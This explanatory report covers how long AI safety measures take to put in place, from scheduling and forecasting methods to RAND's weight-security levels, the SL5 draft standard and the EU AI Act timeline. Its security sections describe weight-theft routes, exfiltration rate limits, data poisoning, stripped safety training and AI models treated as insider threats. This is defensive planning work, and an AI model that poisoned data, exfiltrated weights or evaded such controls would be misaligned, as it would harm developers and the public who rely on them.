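# How long AI safety and security measures take to put in place

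## What a lead time is and how to estimate one

AI safety and security measures are the steps that AI developers, governments and researchers take to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. They include locks and guards around model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model), laws, agencies to enforce them, technical standards, and research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. A company that already has a stricter filter for dangerous requests can switch it on within weeks. Passing a law and getting an agency running to enforce it takes years, and constructing a building that can keep out a foreign intelligence service may take years too.

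The *lead time* of a measure is the time from the decision to prepare it until it works in practice. Lead times matter for AI because a measure needs to be working by the time AI is capable enough to require it. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which people need a given protection, such as the level at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The *threshold date* is the day some system first reaches that level.

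### The formulas

Two sums connect these dates:

readiness date = start date + lead time

latest start date = threshold date − lead time

The *readiness date* is the day the measure begins to work. The *latest start date* is the last day work can start if the measure is to be ready when the threshold is crossed. Starting later leaves an *exposure period*, from the day the threshold is crossed to the readiness date.

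Suppose a government decides on 1 January 2027 to prepare a measure with a lead time of 30 months. The readiness date is 1 July 2029. If an AI system crosses the relevant threshold on 1 January 2029, the exposure period is six months. The latest start date was 1 July 2026, which has already passed as of October 2026.

Exposure is the readiness date minus the threshold date, which equals the actual start date minus the latest start date, or zero if the result is negative. In the example above, both differences are six months. Each month of delay past the latest start date adds a month of exposure. Underestimating the lead time has the same effect. If the measure above really takes 42 months, exposure grows from six months to eighteen, even if work starts on the planned date. The threshold date is also uncertain, and in practice a planner works with a probability distribution over possible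 dates, but people can study lead times in records of completed work.

### Where the counting stops

A lead time means little unless we know which event ends it. Suppose a government decides in January 2027 to draft a law. The legislature passes it and the head of state signs it in July 2028. It enters into force in January 2029, its first enforceable duty begins in January 2030, and the first company shows an inspector that it complies in July 2030. The lead time is 18 months if it ends when the law is signed, but 42 months if it ends when the first company demonstrates compliance.

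A lead time used to decide when to begin should end when the protection exists. A law requiring companies to guard their model weights doesn't protect those weights as soon as it is signed. The first verified compliance is a better end point, although some companies will anticipate the duty and comply before it binds them, so their protection starts earlier. The choice also depends on the measure. If the aim is only to give an agency the power to demand documents, entry into force may be enough. A planner can't conclude that standards are quicker than laws by comparing the time to publish a standard with the time until companies comply with a law.

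The start date of a lead time needs to be chosen with the same care. Officials and experts often discuss a measure for years before anyone decides to prepare it, and a count that starts when a bill reaches the legislature leaves out the time spent drafting it.

### The critical path

Most measures have several steps, some of which have to wait for others. The US Government Accountability Office's *Ten Best Practices* for schedules define the critical path as the longest path through the sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest possible completion date. Steps off the critical path have *float*, the time they can slip before the end date moves.

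In an invented example, a law takes 18 months to pass. Staffing the agency that will enforce it takes another 12 months and can't begin before the law exists, because the law creates the posts and the budget. The agency also needs a technical standard to enforce, which takes 30 months to write.

If the standard is written after the law, that work starts in month 18 and ends in month 48. The agency has its staff by month 30 but has nothing to enforce until month 48, so staffing has 18 months of float. The critical path is the law and then the standard, and the lead time is 48 months.

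If the standard's authors begin on the first day, they finish in month 30, the same month in which the agency fills its last post. This cuts the lead time to 30 months without anyone working faster. The authors may have to redo some of the standard because they start writing before they have seen the law's text. But even six months of revision at the end would bring the total only to 36 months, a year less than if they had waited for the law. Further savings are harder. Writing the standard faster would not by itself shorten the 30-month lead time, because the law and the staffing still take 30 months together.

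The US Department of Energy tells its project managers to identify equipment and materials that they must order before construction starts to avoid stalling it, a task it calls *Identification of Long Lead Procurements*. Data centres need many such items. Ramnauth (2026), in *What is owner-furnished contractor-installed procurement?*, reports from practice that generators, switchgear, cooling plant and backup power systems often take several months to manufacture. Ordering the slowest component early can shorten the whole project, while adding builders on site may not.

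### Adding up the stages

People usually estimate a lead time by adding up how long each stage takes, looking at the records of similar past projects, or asking experts.

The example above added up the time each step takes. This method shows where the time goes, and so where someone might save some. GAO also advises planners to base the duration of each activity on historical data and to run a schedule risk analysis, a statistical simulation that gives the level of confidence in any completion date. Without these, the method tends to underestimate the lead time, as simple arithmetic shows.

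Lead time estimates can come out too short because planners tend to write down the usual duration of each stage. Suppose a measure has five stages in a row, and each usually takes 6 months but takes 18 months one time in five. The usual durations add up to 30 months. But each stage takes 8.4 months on average, so the average total is 42 months. If delays in different stages are independent, the chance that all five take their usual time is only about one in three.

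A plan with many parallel chains can finish late even if the estimate for each chain is realistic. In the faster plan above, the standard and the staffed agency are both due in month 30. If each has an even chance of being ready by then, and the two are independent, the chance that both are ready is one in four.

And there are stages that nobody thought to list. No arithmetic helps with those.

### Why the people doing the work guess too low

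The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran into the last problem in the 1970s, after he gathered a team to write a school curriculum and textbook on decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. *Beware the 'inside view'* gives his account. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and completed the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it. The lead time from that conversation to the finished text was therefore eight years, but the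 project has no lead time to a measure that works in practice, because it never produced one.

Fox knew how comparable projects had gone, yet his own written estimate had been as hopeful as the others. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's way of forecasting the *inside view*, in which people look at their own plan and extrapolate from the work done so far. The *outside view* starts from what happened to comparable projects. People commit the *planning fallacy* when they are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late.

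*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of Canadian university students. The first study asked 37 psychology students who were near the end of an honours thesis to predict three completion dates: the most accurate date they could give, the date if everything went as well as possible, and the date if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in. The 33 students who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days as their most accurate estimate, but took 55.5. Only 29.7 percent of students finished by the date they had given as most accurate. The worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and only 48.7 percent of students finished by their worst-case date. An expert's "worst case" is therefore not a safe upper limit on a lead time.

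The students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77). People seem to be much better at ranking tasks by length than at estimating how long each will take, so their estimates may still help a planner decide which measure to begin first.

In the second study, 104 students each named one academic and one private task that they meant to finish within a week. The academic tasks took 10.7 days rather than the expected 5.8, and the private tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 days rather than 5.0. On average, the students were 74 percent certain that they would finish their academic tasks on time, but 37 percent did. Half of the students knew that the researchers would check their accuracy. This made no difference, which suggests that the students weren't only trying to look good.

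The later studies looked for the cause. When 78 students thought aloud while predicting, 71 percent of their thoughts concerned plans for the task, 3 percent possible obstacles and 1 percent problems they had had before. Buehler and colleagues then gave 123 students a computer exercise of about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and varied what the students did before predicting:

| Before predicting, the student | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, days | Finished in the predicted time |
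|---|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| recalled similar past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| recalled them and described how this one could end the same way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering past experience barely reduced the students' optimism, which went away only when they had to connect that experience to the task in hand. Even then their predictions were no more accurate, because some students now overestimated the time by as much as others underestimated it. Removing the optimism still helps when finishing late does more harm than finishing early, as may be true of a safety measure, but the technique helps less than people sometimes claim.

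In the last study, outsiders predicted when 41 of these students would finish. The students expected to take 5.5 days and actually took 6.8, while the outsiders overestimated at 8.5. An estimate from someone outside the project is a useful second opinion, but it probably shouldn't replace the estimate of the person doing the work.

It is unclear how far these findings carry over to a parliament or a security team, because the subjects were students and the tasks took days or weeks. Large organisations estimate in groups, and some researchers think that groups correct the errors of individuals. The evidence is thin, but Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Kidd in which professional engineers, judging as a group, consistently underestimated the time for equipment overhauls in power stations. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, lists studies that found it in personal,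 academic and work-related tasks. The tendency to underestimate looks dependable, but its size in lawmaking or standard-setting has to be estimated from records of those activities.

### Records of similar projects

*Reference-class forecasting* is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster picks a class of comparable finished projects, compares their actual times with their planned times, and uses the resulting distribution to estimate the new project's likely overrun. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, presents it as a way to avoid human bias by looking directly at outcomes. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. The UK was the first European government to require it, for the costs of new transport projects.

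The most detailed public figures on schedules come from that British practice. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), prepared by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, compares planned and actual times from approval of the full business case to opening. The last column of the table below applies the figures to a hypothetical 30-month plan.

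| Type of project | Number of projects | Median overrun | Overrun that 80% of projects stayed within | 30-month plan at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% | 48 months |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% | 47 months |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% | 42 months |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% | 50 months |
| IT systems | 1,318 | 0% | 58% | 47 months |

The median overruns are surprisingly small, and half of the IT projects finished on time or early. The worst fifth of projects overran by much more, so the right allowance depends on how sure a planner wants to be of finishing on time. A planner who accepts an even chance could leave a 30-month building plan nearly as it is, while one who wants a four-in-five chance needs to allow 50 months. How much certainty to aim for depends on the harm from being late and the disadvantages of starting too soon.

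The method's weak point is the choice of class. The same data include 36 UK IT projects, with a median overrun of 51 percent and an 80 percent level of 140 percent. A British official with a 30-month IT plan would therefore allow 47 months on the worldwide figures and 72 on the UK ones. The UK class fits better but has far fewer projects. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found the same trade-off throughout between broad classes, which mix dissimilar cases, and narrow ones, which have too few cases for reliable statistics. According to the UK government report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for useful results.

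Some AI measures have no past cases from which to estimate a lead time. Fusion power has the same problem, and Cantarelli and colleagues report that Brown, Lux and Cowan (2024) addressed it by using projects of similar novelty and complexity from other fields. This approach is sensible, but the result depends on which projects are judged similar, and an advocate of a measure can choose projects that give the answer he wants.

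The evidence for reference class forecasting is also narrower than its reputation suggests, since most of the tests concern costs rather than time. A study of 420 Turkish public buildings found that it improved cost forecasts, but Themsen followed a large Danish public project and found no improvement. Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma reported in 2017 that nobody had validated the method by experiment outside engineering. Critics add that correcting a forecast using past overruns doesn't explain what caused them. For laws and standards, a planner can therefore take a starting figure from a reference class and adjust it for known differences, which is all Kahneman recommends. He calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years his own team took a fluke.

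The third way is to ask experts, which works best when combined with a record. An expert who gives a number straight away will probably give the inside view, as Fox did. It is better to ask what happened to similar projects, including those that failed, as Kahneman did in his second question to Fox.

### The cases that never finished

That question matters because most records contain only successes. A list of enacted laws leaves out the bills that failed. A list of published standards leaves out the drafts that committees are still debating, which tend to be the slow ones. The British transport figures have the same gap, since a project that never opened has no opening date to compare with its plan.

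The thesis study shows how large the effect can be. Its average of 55.5 days covers only the 33 students who finished before the researchers stopped recording, two semesters after the telephone call. Four others had not finished by then. If two semesters are about 240 days, and all four had handed in their theses the next day, the average for the whole group would have been about 75 days.

Estimates based only on finished work understate lead times most in recent fields. For example, a sample of finished AI standards begun three years ago can include ones that took one or two years, but not ones that take four.

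Statisticians deal with this through *survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. An unfinished case, which statisticians call *censored*, still gives a minimum lead time. If a draft is unfinished after 28 months, its lead time is more than 28 months. The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts a censored case for as long as it was observed, then drops it without treating it as finished.

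In an invented example of ten standards projects, six reached publication after 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48 months, and four are still in draft at 20, 28, 40 and 50 months. At each publication age, the estimator calculates what share of the projects known to be in progress just before that age remained unpublished, then multiplies that share by the shares from all earlier publication ages.

| Month of a publication | Projects still in progress and under observation | Share remaining after it | Estimated share still unpublished |
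|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 18 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 24 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 30 | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 36 | 4 | 3/4 | 41% |
| 48 | 2 | 1/2 | 21% |

The count falls from 9 to 7 between months 18 and 24 because one project reached publication and another, still in draft, had been running for only 20 months. The estimated share of unpublished standards drops below half in month 36, so the median lead time is 36 months. The six finished projects alone have a median of 27 months, so a planner who relied on them would start nine months too late.

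The method assumes that the open drafts are like the finished ones of the same age. If they are open because their subject is contentious, 36 months is still an underestimate.

It also assumes that every open case may still finish, which is false for an abandoned bill. Suppose the sponsors of the four open drafts had given up. The estimator would put the share published by month 48 at 79 percent, but the true share would be 60 percent and would never rise. Abandoned cases have to stay in the total as failures, which gives the planner two numbers: the chance that a measure of this kind is ever finished, and the time it takes if it is. Among the curriculum teams that Fox remembered, the chance was 60 percent and the time was seven to ten years. Anyone who needed an 80 percent chance of getting such a textbook would have had to add a second team, because starting early would not have raised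 the first team's chance of finishing.

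## Securing model weights against theft

A thief who has a model's weights can remove the limits its developer trained into the model. Jeffrey Ladish, formerly on the security team at the AI company Anthropic, says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his research group removed the safety training from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, using weights that Meta had published. Later measures can't recover a stolen copy, so even a short exposure period can do permanent damage.

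The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which is too much to memorise and hard to move unnoticed. The research ideas behind the model are much easier to steal. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, counts the loss of one kilobyte of the best recent ideas as a serious leak, while it puts the weights at about two terabytes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses a separate five-level scale for such ideas because they are found in source code, conversations and people's heads. The levels below concern weights only.

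### The five security levels

Most people in the field use the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024). The paper draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines each security level (SL) by the class it should stop. The attacker figures below follow Dean's summary of RAND's definitions. The last column gives examples of what RAND adds at each level to everything from the levels below.

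| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget and time for one operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000, several days | Multifactor login, access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000, several weeks | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, about 10 professionals | up to $1 million, several months | Insider threat programme, restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
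| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, about 100 people | up to $10 million, about a year | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, about 1,000 people | up to $1 billion, several years | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The SL5 attacker also has expertise years ahead of public knowledge and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. RAND expects only a handful of such operations, and it cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that someone could plausibly claim stops most of them. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest ones.

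RAND did not estimate how many months any security level would take to reach. Its team wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that some of the work might take years. They generally advised organisations to finish one level before investing in the next. But an organisation that has to move up several levels within a few years may need to start the slow measures from the higher levels in parallel.

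### How far companies have got

Anthropic provides the case with the clearest dates. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's protections to what it can do. In May 2025, 20 months later, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated the policy's third level of protections, ASL-3.

It is less clear how much protection Anthropic put in place in those 20 months. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog that examines AI companies' safety plans, the ASL-3 security standard aimed to protect weights against most attackers. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3, however, is supposed to stop insiders. AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic added the exception for insiders at the last minute, and presumes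 that it did so because it couldn't meet the earlier wording, though Anthropic may have had other reasons. Either way, the change made the standard easier to meet, so 20 months is probably too short an estimate for the whole of SL3, even at a willing and well-funded company.

Hiring took up part of the time. Ladish recalls that in 2022 Anthropic's security team was himself and one colleague, both part-time. By February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people and planned to double soon.

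Other developers had promised less when AI Lab Watch reviewed their policies. Google DeepMind recommended levels from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4, with the highest for models that do AI research with almost no human involvement. OpenAI described a "High" standard that looked to AI Lab Watch like SL2 or slightly better, and left its "Critical" standard for later. Anthropic promised protection against states at its next level but had not specified the measures, and it has since rewritten its policy. None of these documents shows that the protection exists. AI Lab Watch points out that a company has no simple way to prove its security level to outsiders, so its rivals have to trust its claims.

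We have only informed guesses about the security levels that laboratories have actually reached. Ladish put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3 in February 2024. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL2 in December 2024, and thought that Google might be at SL3. Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force described below, estimated informally in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart (2025), *Security*) that most frontier laboratories were at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3, with perhaps a few advanced ones starting on SL4 and some much further behind. These guesses are too coarse to measure progress, but they suggest that most companies are starting their work toward SL5 from somewhere near the middle of the scale.

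### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that began in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology. It wants American AI companies to have the option of SL5, by building the slow parts in advance so that they can activate the rest within about six months. Its first draft standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out a year later. Version 0.1 deliberately covers only the requirements with long lead times. Thiergart and colleagues write that companies must plan for them years ahead. They don't give a duration for each requirement, but they explain why each is slow, which is enough to work out where the critical path might run.

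### Shielded buildings

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals as they work, and a well-equipped spy can recover secrets from these signals or from small changes in the power supply. Thiergart and colleagues therefore take their construction rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for rooms that hold its most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier against radio signals and eavesdropping. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Every entrance has a vestibule with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. The racks that hold the most sensitive models get a second shield, which cuts the power of emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

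All this is hard to add to a finished data centre, because every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the barrier has to keep it intact. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and sometimes the only option. How companies design data centres now will therefore largely determine which sites could reach SL5 in two or three years.

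No record exists of how long an SL5 data centre for leading AI models takes to build. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of such models and defend them against the strongest states. Some parts of the work have known lead times. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* puts the wait for the electrical transformers in large power projects at one to two years, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. Ordinary data centres face these waits too, but a company that can't convert its existing sites to SL5 has to go through them again to build new ones.

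Nevo proposes building in three steps: a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that only run trained models, then full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The pilots would reveal design mistakes while they are still cheap to correct. They would also make the whole project take longer, unless the government overlaps the steps and accepts some rebuilding.

Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide whether the weights need their own rack, room or building, and whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. Until someone settles these questions, an architect can either wait or design for the strictest requirements, which costs more.

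SL5 security may take less time to put in place for some uses. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for SL5 sites that only run finished models, and concluded that builders could implement it today with proven technologies. The design covers a narrower job than RAND's 2024 verdict did, so the new conclusion doesn't necessarily reverse that verdict. The sites would have fixed software, little connectivity and tight restrictions on who may enter, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilots. They could protect a model that turns out to be dangerous after training, but not while a company is still training it. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototypes first, so even if work started today, the sites would not be ready until later.

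### Isolated networks

The draft standard requires all work on protected models to take place on an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to any outside network. The weights are kept in smaller isolated areas within it, called Weight Enclaves. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, which rules out the interactive experiments that many researchers do now.

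The last line of defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the hardware lets out at most *r* bytes a second, a thief who captures all the outgoing traffic needs at least *S/r* seconds to get a full copy. For a two-terabyte model, the minimum is about ten years at 6,300 bytes a second, which is roughly a thousand English words a second. With a limit a thousand times higher, the minimum is less than four days.

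A limit of a thousand words a second is far too low for a popular chatbot, but Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that uses its models for in-house AI research. They also suggest ways to reduce traffic, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply over rate limits. Some considered them very useful, with almost no drawbacks, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

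A company could install the limiting hardware fairly late, but reorganising its research around the limit is slow. Engineers have to work out which tasks need the weights, move those tasks inside, and rewrite the software so that little data has to come out. In her talk, Thiergart asked how to get radically simpler training software within one to two years. She posed this as an open problem, so the timeframe is what she hopes for and shouldn't be used as an estimate in a plan.

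Links between sites could make SL5 take much longer to reach. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and any data above the outbound limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to spread a training run over distant data centres. They don't know whether long-distance links can withstand a top state attacker, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. If they can't, a company that wants to train at SL5 in the usual way needs one site with enough space and electricity for the whole run, and has to choose that site before it builds anything.

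### Chips with security built in

AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators. In most data centres, an ordinary computer called the host controls these chips. An attacker who takes over the host can access what the accelerator is processing. Under the draft standard, accelerators must block the host from accessing their memory, run only signed code, encrypt the traffic between chips, resist physical tampering and prove their identity to a remote checker.

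These functions are built into the chip's hardware, so chip companies must design them in before *tapeout*, when they send the finished design to the factory. Software updates cannot add them later. A buyer therefore has to give the chip company its requirements before the architecture is settled, or wait for the next generation of chips. Once it has those requirements, the chip company still has to finish the design, have the chips made and deliver them, and the buyer has to test a sample and install the chips in its racks.

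Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years. The history of *confidential computing*, in which hardware shields data while a processor is working on it, gives some idea of how many. Nvidia published an account of the technique on its H100 accelerator in August 2023. RAND still considered it immature in mid-2024, though feasible in the near term. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that memory isolation on Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, still depended on the host's processor, and that vendors didn't claim that their commercial products could withstand physical attack. The feature Thiergart and colleagues want had still not arrived 31 months after the H100 account, so this censored case gives only a minimum. It is also weak evidence, since Nvidia may not have been trying to build what SL5 needs.

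The requirements also grow while the designers work. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Rubin generation raises the traffic between chips in a rack from 130 to 260 terabytes a second, and encryption has to keep pace.

A laboratory might be able to avoid relying on the chip companies by restricting its accelerators to a fixed set of large, pre-combined operations, after verifying that no sequence of them can leak the weights. It would then not have to wait for a new chip development cycle, but the software would be much harder to write. Whether this works for real training runs is another of the standard's open questions.

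### Vetted staff

Dean assumes that at the end of 2024 about a thousand employees of the leading American AI companies could interact with model weights in their daily work. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was neither necessary nor feasible.

Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting every job into five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the long disclosure form for US government security clearances, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. The company would also interview applicants for the two highest levels and their referees. Only the small group at the top level could enter the secure area without an escort, and they would have to escort everyone who came to make repairs. Two authorised people would have to be present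 at all times. Staffing the area around the clock would therefore take 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

A company can write a scheme for vetting and monitoring staff in weeks. Running it takes longer, because the company needs investigators, legal advice for each place where it has offices, and enough people who pass. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring. Late vetting also creates a problem that late construction does not, because a person found to be a risk may already have had access for years.

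It is doubtful whether private vetting can be good enough. A company may use only sources it can lawfully access, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 requires the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Using the government's existing clearance system would not solve the problem. Thiergart called it too slow for the AI industry, many of whose technical staff aren't US citizens. Nevo thinks better screening may need exceptions from employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent. If those exceptions are needed, the lead time for vetted staff includes the time it takes to pass a law.

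Files from background checks would attract spies. Ladish recounts how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the kind of information people disclose on the SF-86, the security clearance questionnaire. A private archive of such information would also need SL5 protection.

### Suppliers and incoming data

An attacker who can alter a chip in the factory can install a back door beneath every other defence. Under the draft standard, companies should therefore list and assess their suppliers, pass security duties down to subcontractors, and inspect important parts, with X-rays if necessary. Ladish cites the example of the F-35 fighter. Chinese hackers obtained many of its plans by breaking into less secure companies in the project and working inwards from there.

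Contracts and parts lists are cheap to change before an order is placed but expensive afterwards. Moving production takes longer than changing either. IAPS wants Western countries to shift key data-centre components away from Chinese suppliers, while Thiergart told her audience that there was no time to bring the whole supply chain home and other controls would have to compensate.

An early start also matters because the SL5 attacker may spend several years on one operation, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. If a company installs equipment in 2026 and relies on it in 2029, such an attacker has three years to prepare. Activating the remaining controls in 2029 won't remove a device that someone planted earlier.

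Outside data is also part of a company's supply chain, and text or code can carry hidden instructions or *poison*, examples that train a harmful behaviour into the model. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. The holding area is easy to build, but nobody knows how to build a screen that stops a skilled attacker, and they admit that this will take research breakthroughs. Commissioning the research early doesn't guarantee those breakthroughs, so a company also needs a plan for doing without such a screen.

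### Estimates for the whole

Several people have put a time on SL5 as a whole, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| Source | Date | Figure | What it refers to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | up to 5 years | Some of the research and development | His reading of RAND's interim report |
| Dean | April 2025 | about 12 months | From level 3 to level 5, with top-priority government effort | Judgement for a scenario, partly informed by polls at security workshops |
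| Thiergart | May 2025 | within 3 years | Aim for having the option of SL5 | Task Force's mission |
| Nevo | undated | 2 to 3 years | Coordinated national effort | Proposal by RAND's lead author |
| AI Lab Watch | undated | "a couple years" | Shortest time without prohibitive cost | Conversations with security specialists |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | 2028/2029 | Aim for having the option of SL5 | Task Force's mission |

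Dean's 12 months looks like an outlier mostly because he starts counting at level 3, which he has the leading US company reach only in 2026. He also assumes a government that has just seen China steal a model, and AI systems with superhuman skill in cybersecurity. His full path, from level 2 in December 2024 to level 5 at about the end of 2027, takes about three years. His test is stricter than RAND's in requiring a 95 percent chance of defeating the attacker, but looser in covering only attempts to steal the weights in under two months. The workshop polls lend him limited support, since they showed some agreement that SL5 would take more than six months even with government help at top priority, which gives only a minimum.

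The Task Force's dates are goals, and they seem to be based on expectations about AI rather than on estimates of how long the work will take, since the draft standard cites OpenAI's plan for automated researchers by 2028. When Thiergart gave the three-year goal, she also said that the work should happen in one to two years and that the field was probably about three years late. The goal has already slipped a little. Three years from May 2025 would be May 2028, but by March 2026 the Task Force was aiming for 2028/2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably come after automated AI research.

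The same few dozen security specialists advise RAND, sit on the Task Force and talk to bloggers, so these six opinions aren't independent, and their agreement on two to three years is less reassuring than it looks. Most of the sources also have interests that could affect their estimates. Nevo is asking for a large public programme. The Task Force exists to get SL5 built, so it has a reason to stress long lead times, so that companies start now, and another to keep its estimate short enough that they don't give up. The companies whose security chiefs helped with the standard would bear much of the cost. AI Lab Watch has no programme to promote, but it says that it doesn't know the details and is passing on impressions. Ladish hoped that someone would prove his five-year estimate wrong.

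All of these estimates are based on the steps of the work itself, and nobody has finished a comparable project to check them against. The nearest substitute is the British record of ordinary building projects. A company that decided in October 2026 on a 30-month path to SL5 would expect to be ready in April 2029. The British record suggests allowing 50 months for a four-in-five chance of finishing on time, which would move the date to December 2030. Even that is optimistic, because the record covers familiar kinds of buildings, while SL5 also needs new chips and software and perhaps new law.

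### What AI could speed up

The strongest reason to expect shorter times is that AI can now do much of the engineering. AI Lab Watch expects it to speed up some security work dramatically before anyone needs SL5. Securing software is an obvious candidate for this. Nevo notes that a leading laboratory's code can run to billions of lines, and he wants the US government to develop tools that audit such code, rewrite its insecure parts and prove mathematically that the result behaves as specified. A capable model could do much of this work in parallel, day and night.

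AI can do less to shorten the wait for a transformer that takes two years to arrive, or for a chip that has to pass through a factory. Suppose the secure software takes 24 months and the building takes 30, with both done in parallel. If AI cuts the software to 6 months, SL5 still takes 30. The software schedule gains 18 months of extra slack, which would let the company start on it later, with better tools. AI Lab Watch sensibly concludes that companies should for now focus on work that AI won't speed up much, and on work that has to be done before AI can take over the rest.

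AI might shorten the physical work indirectly, by finding designs that need less shielding or fewer custom parts. But it also helps attackers. Thiergart mentions that in May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Nevo expects attackers to adopt such tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve them first. The draft standard also treats AI models as possible insider threats. If a laboratory lets a model write its security software, someone has to check the code before it is used to protect the weights, and the lead time should include that check.

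## Passing a law and bringing it into force

Better screening of laboratory staff may need exceptions from employment law, and a public authority can fine a careless developer only if a statute allows it to. A statute goes through six stages before it takes full effect. Officials or legislators draft a bill. The legislature passes it, usually with changes, and a president, governor or monarch signs it (or, in some systems, vetoes it). The law then enters into force, which makes it valid but doesn't necessarily oblige anyone to do anything yet. After that, the first duty begins to bind companies, and an authority gains the power to investigate and punish those that ignore it. The last three stages can fall on the same day in a short American state law, but the EU spread them over two years for its AI Act.

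### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It sets separate duties for *general-purpose models*, the kind that chatbots run on. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

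| Event | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Council agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 20 |
| Parliament agrees its position | 14 June 2023 | 26 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Parliament passes the Act | 13 March 2024 | 35 |
| Council gives final approval | 21 May 2024 | 37 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 38 |
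| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can investigate and fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
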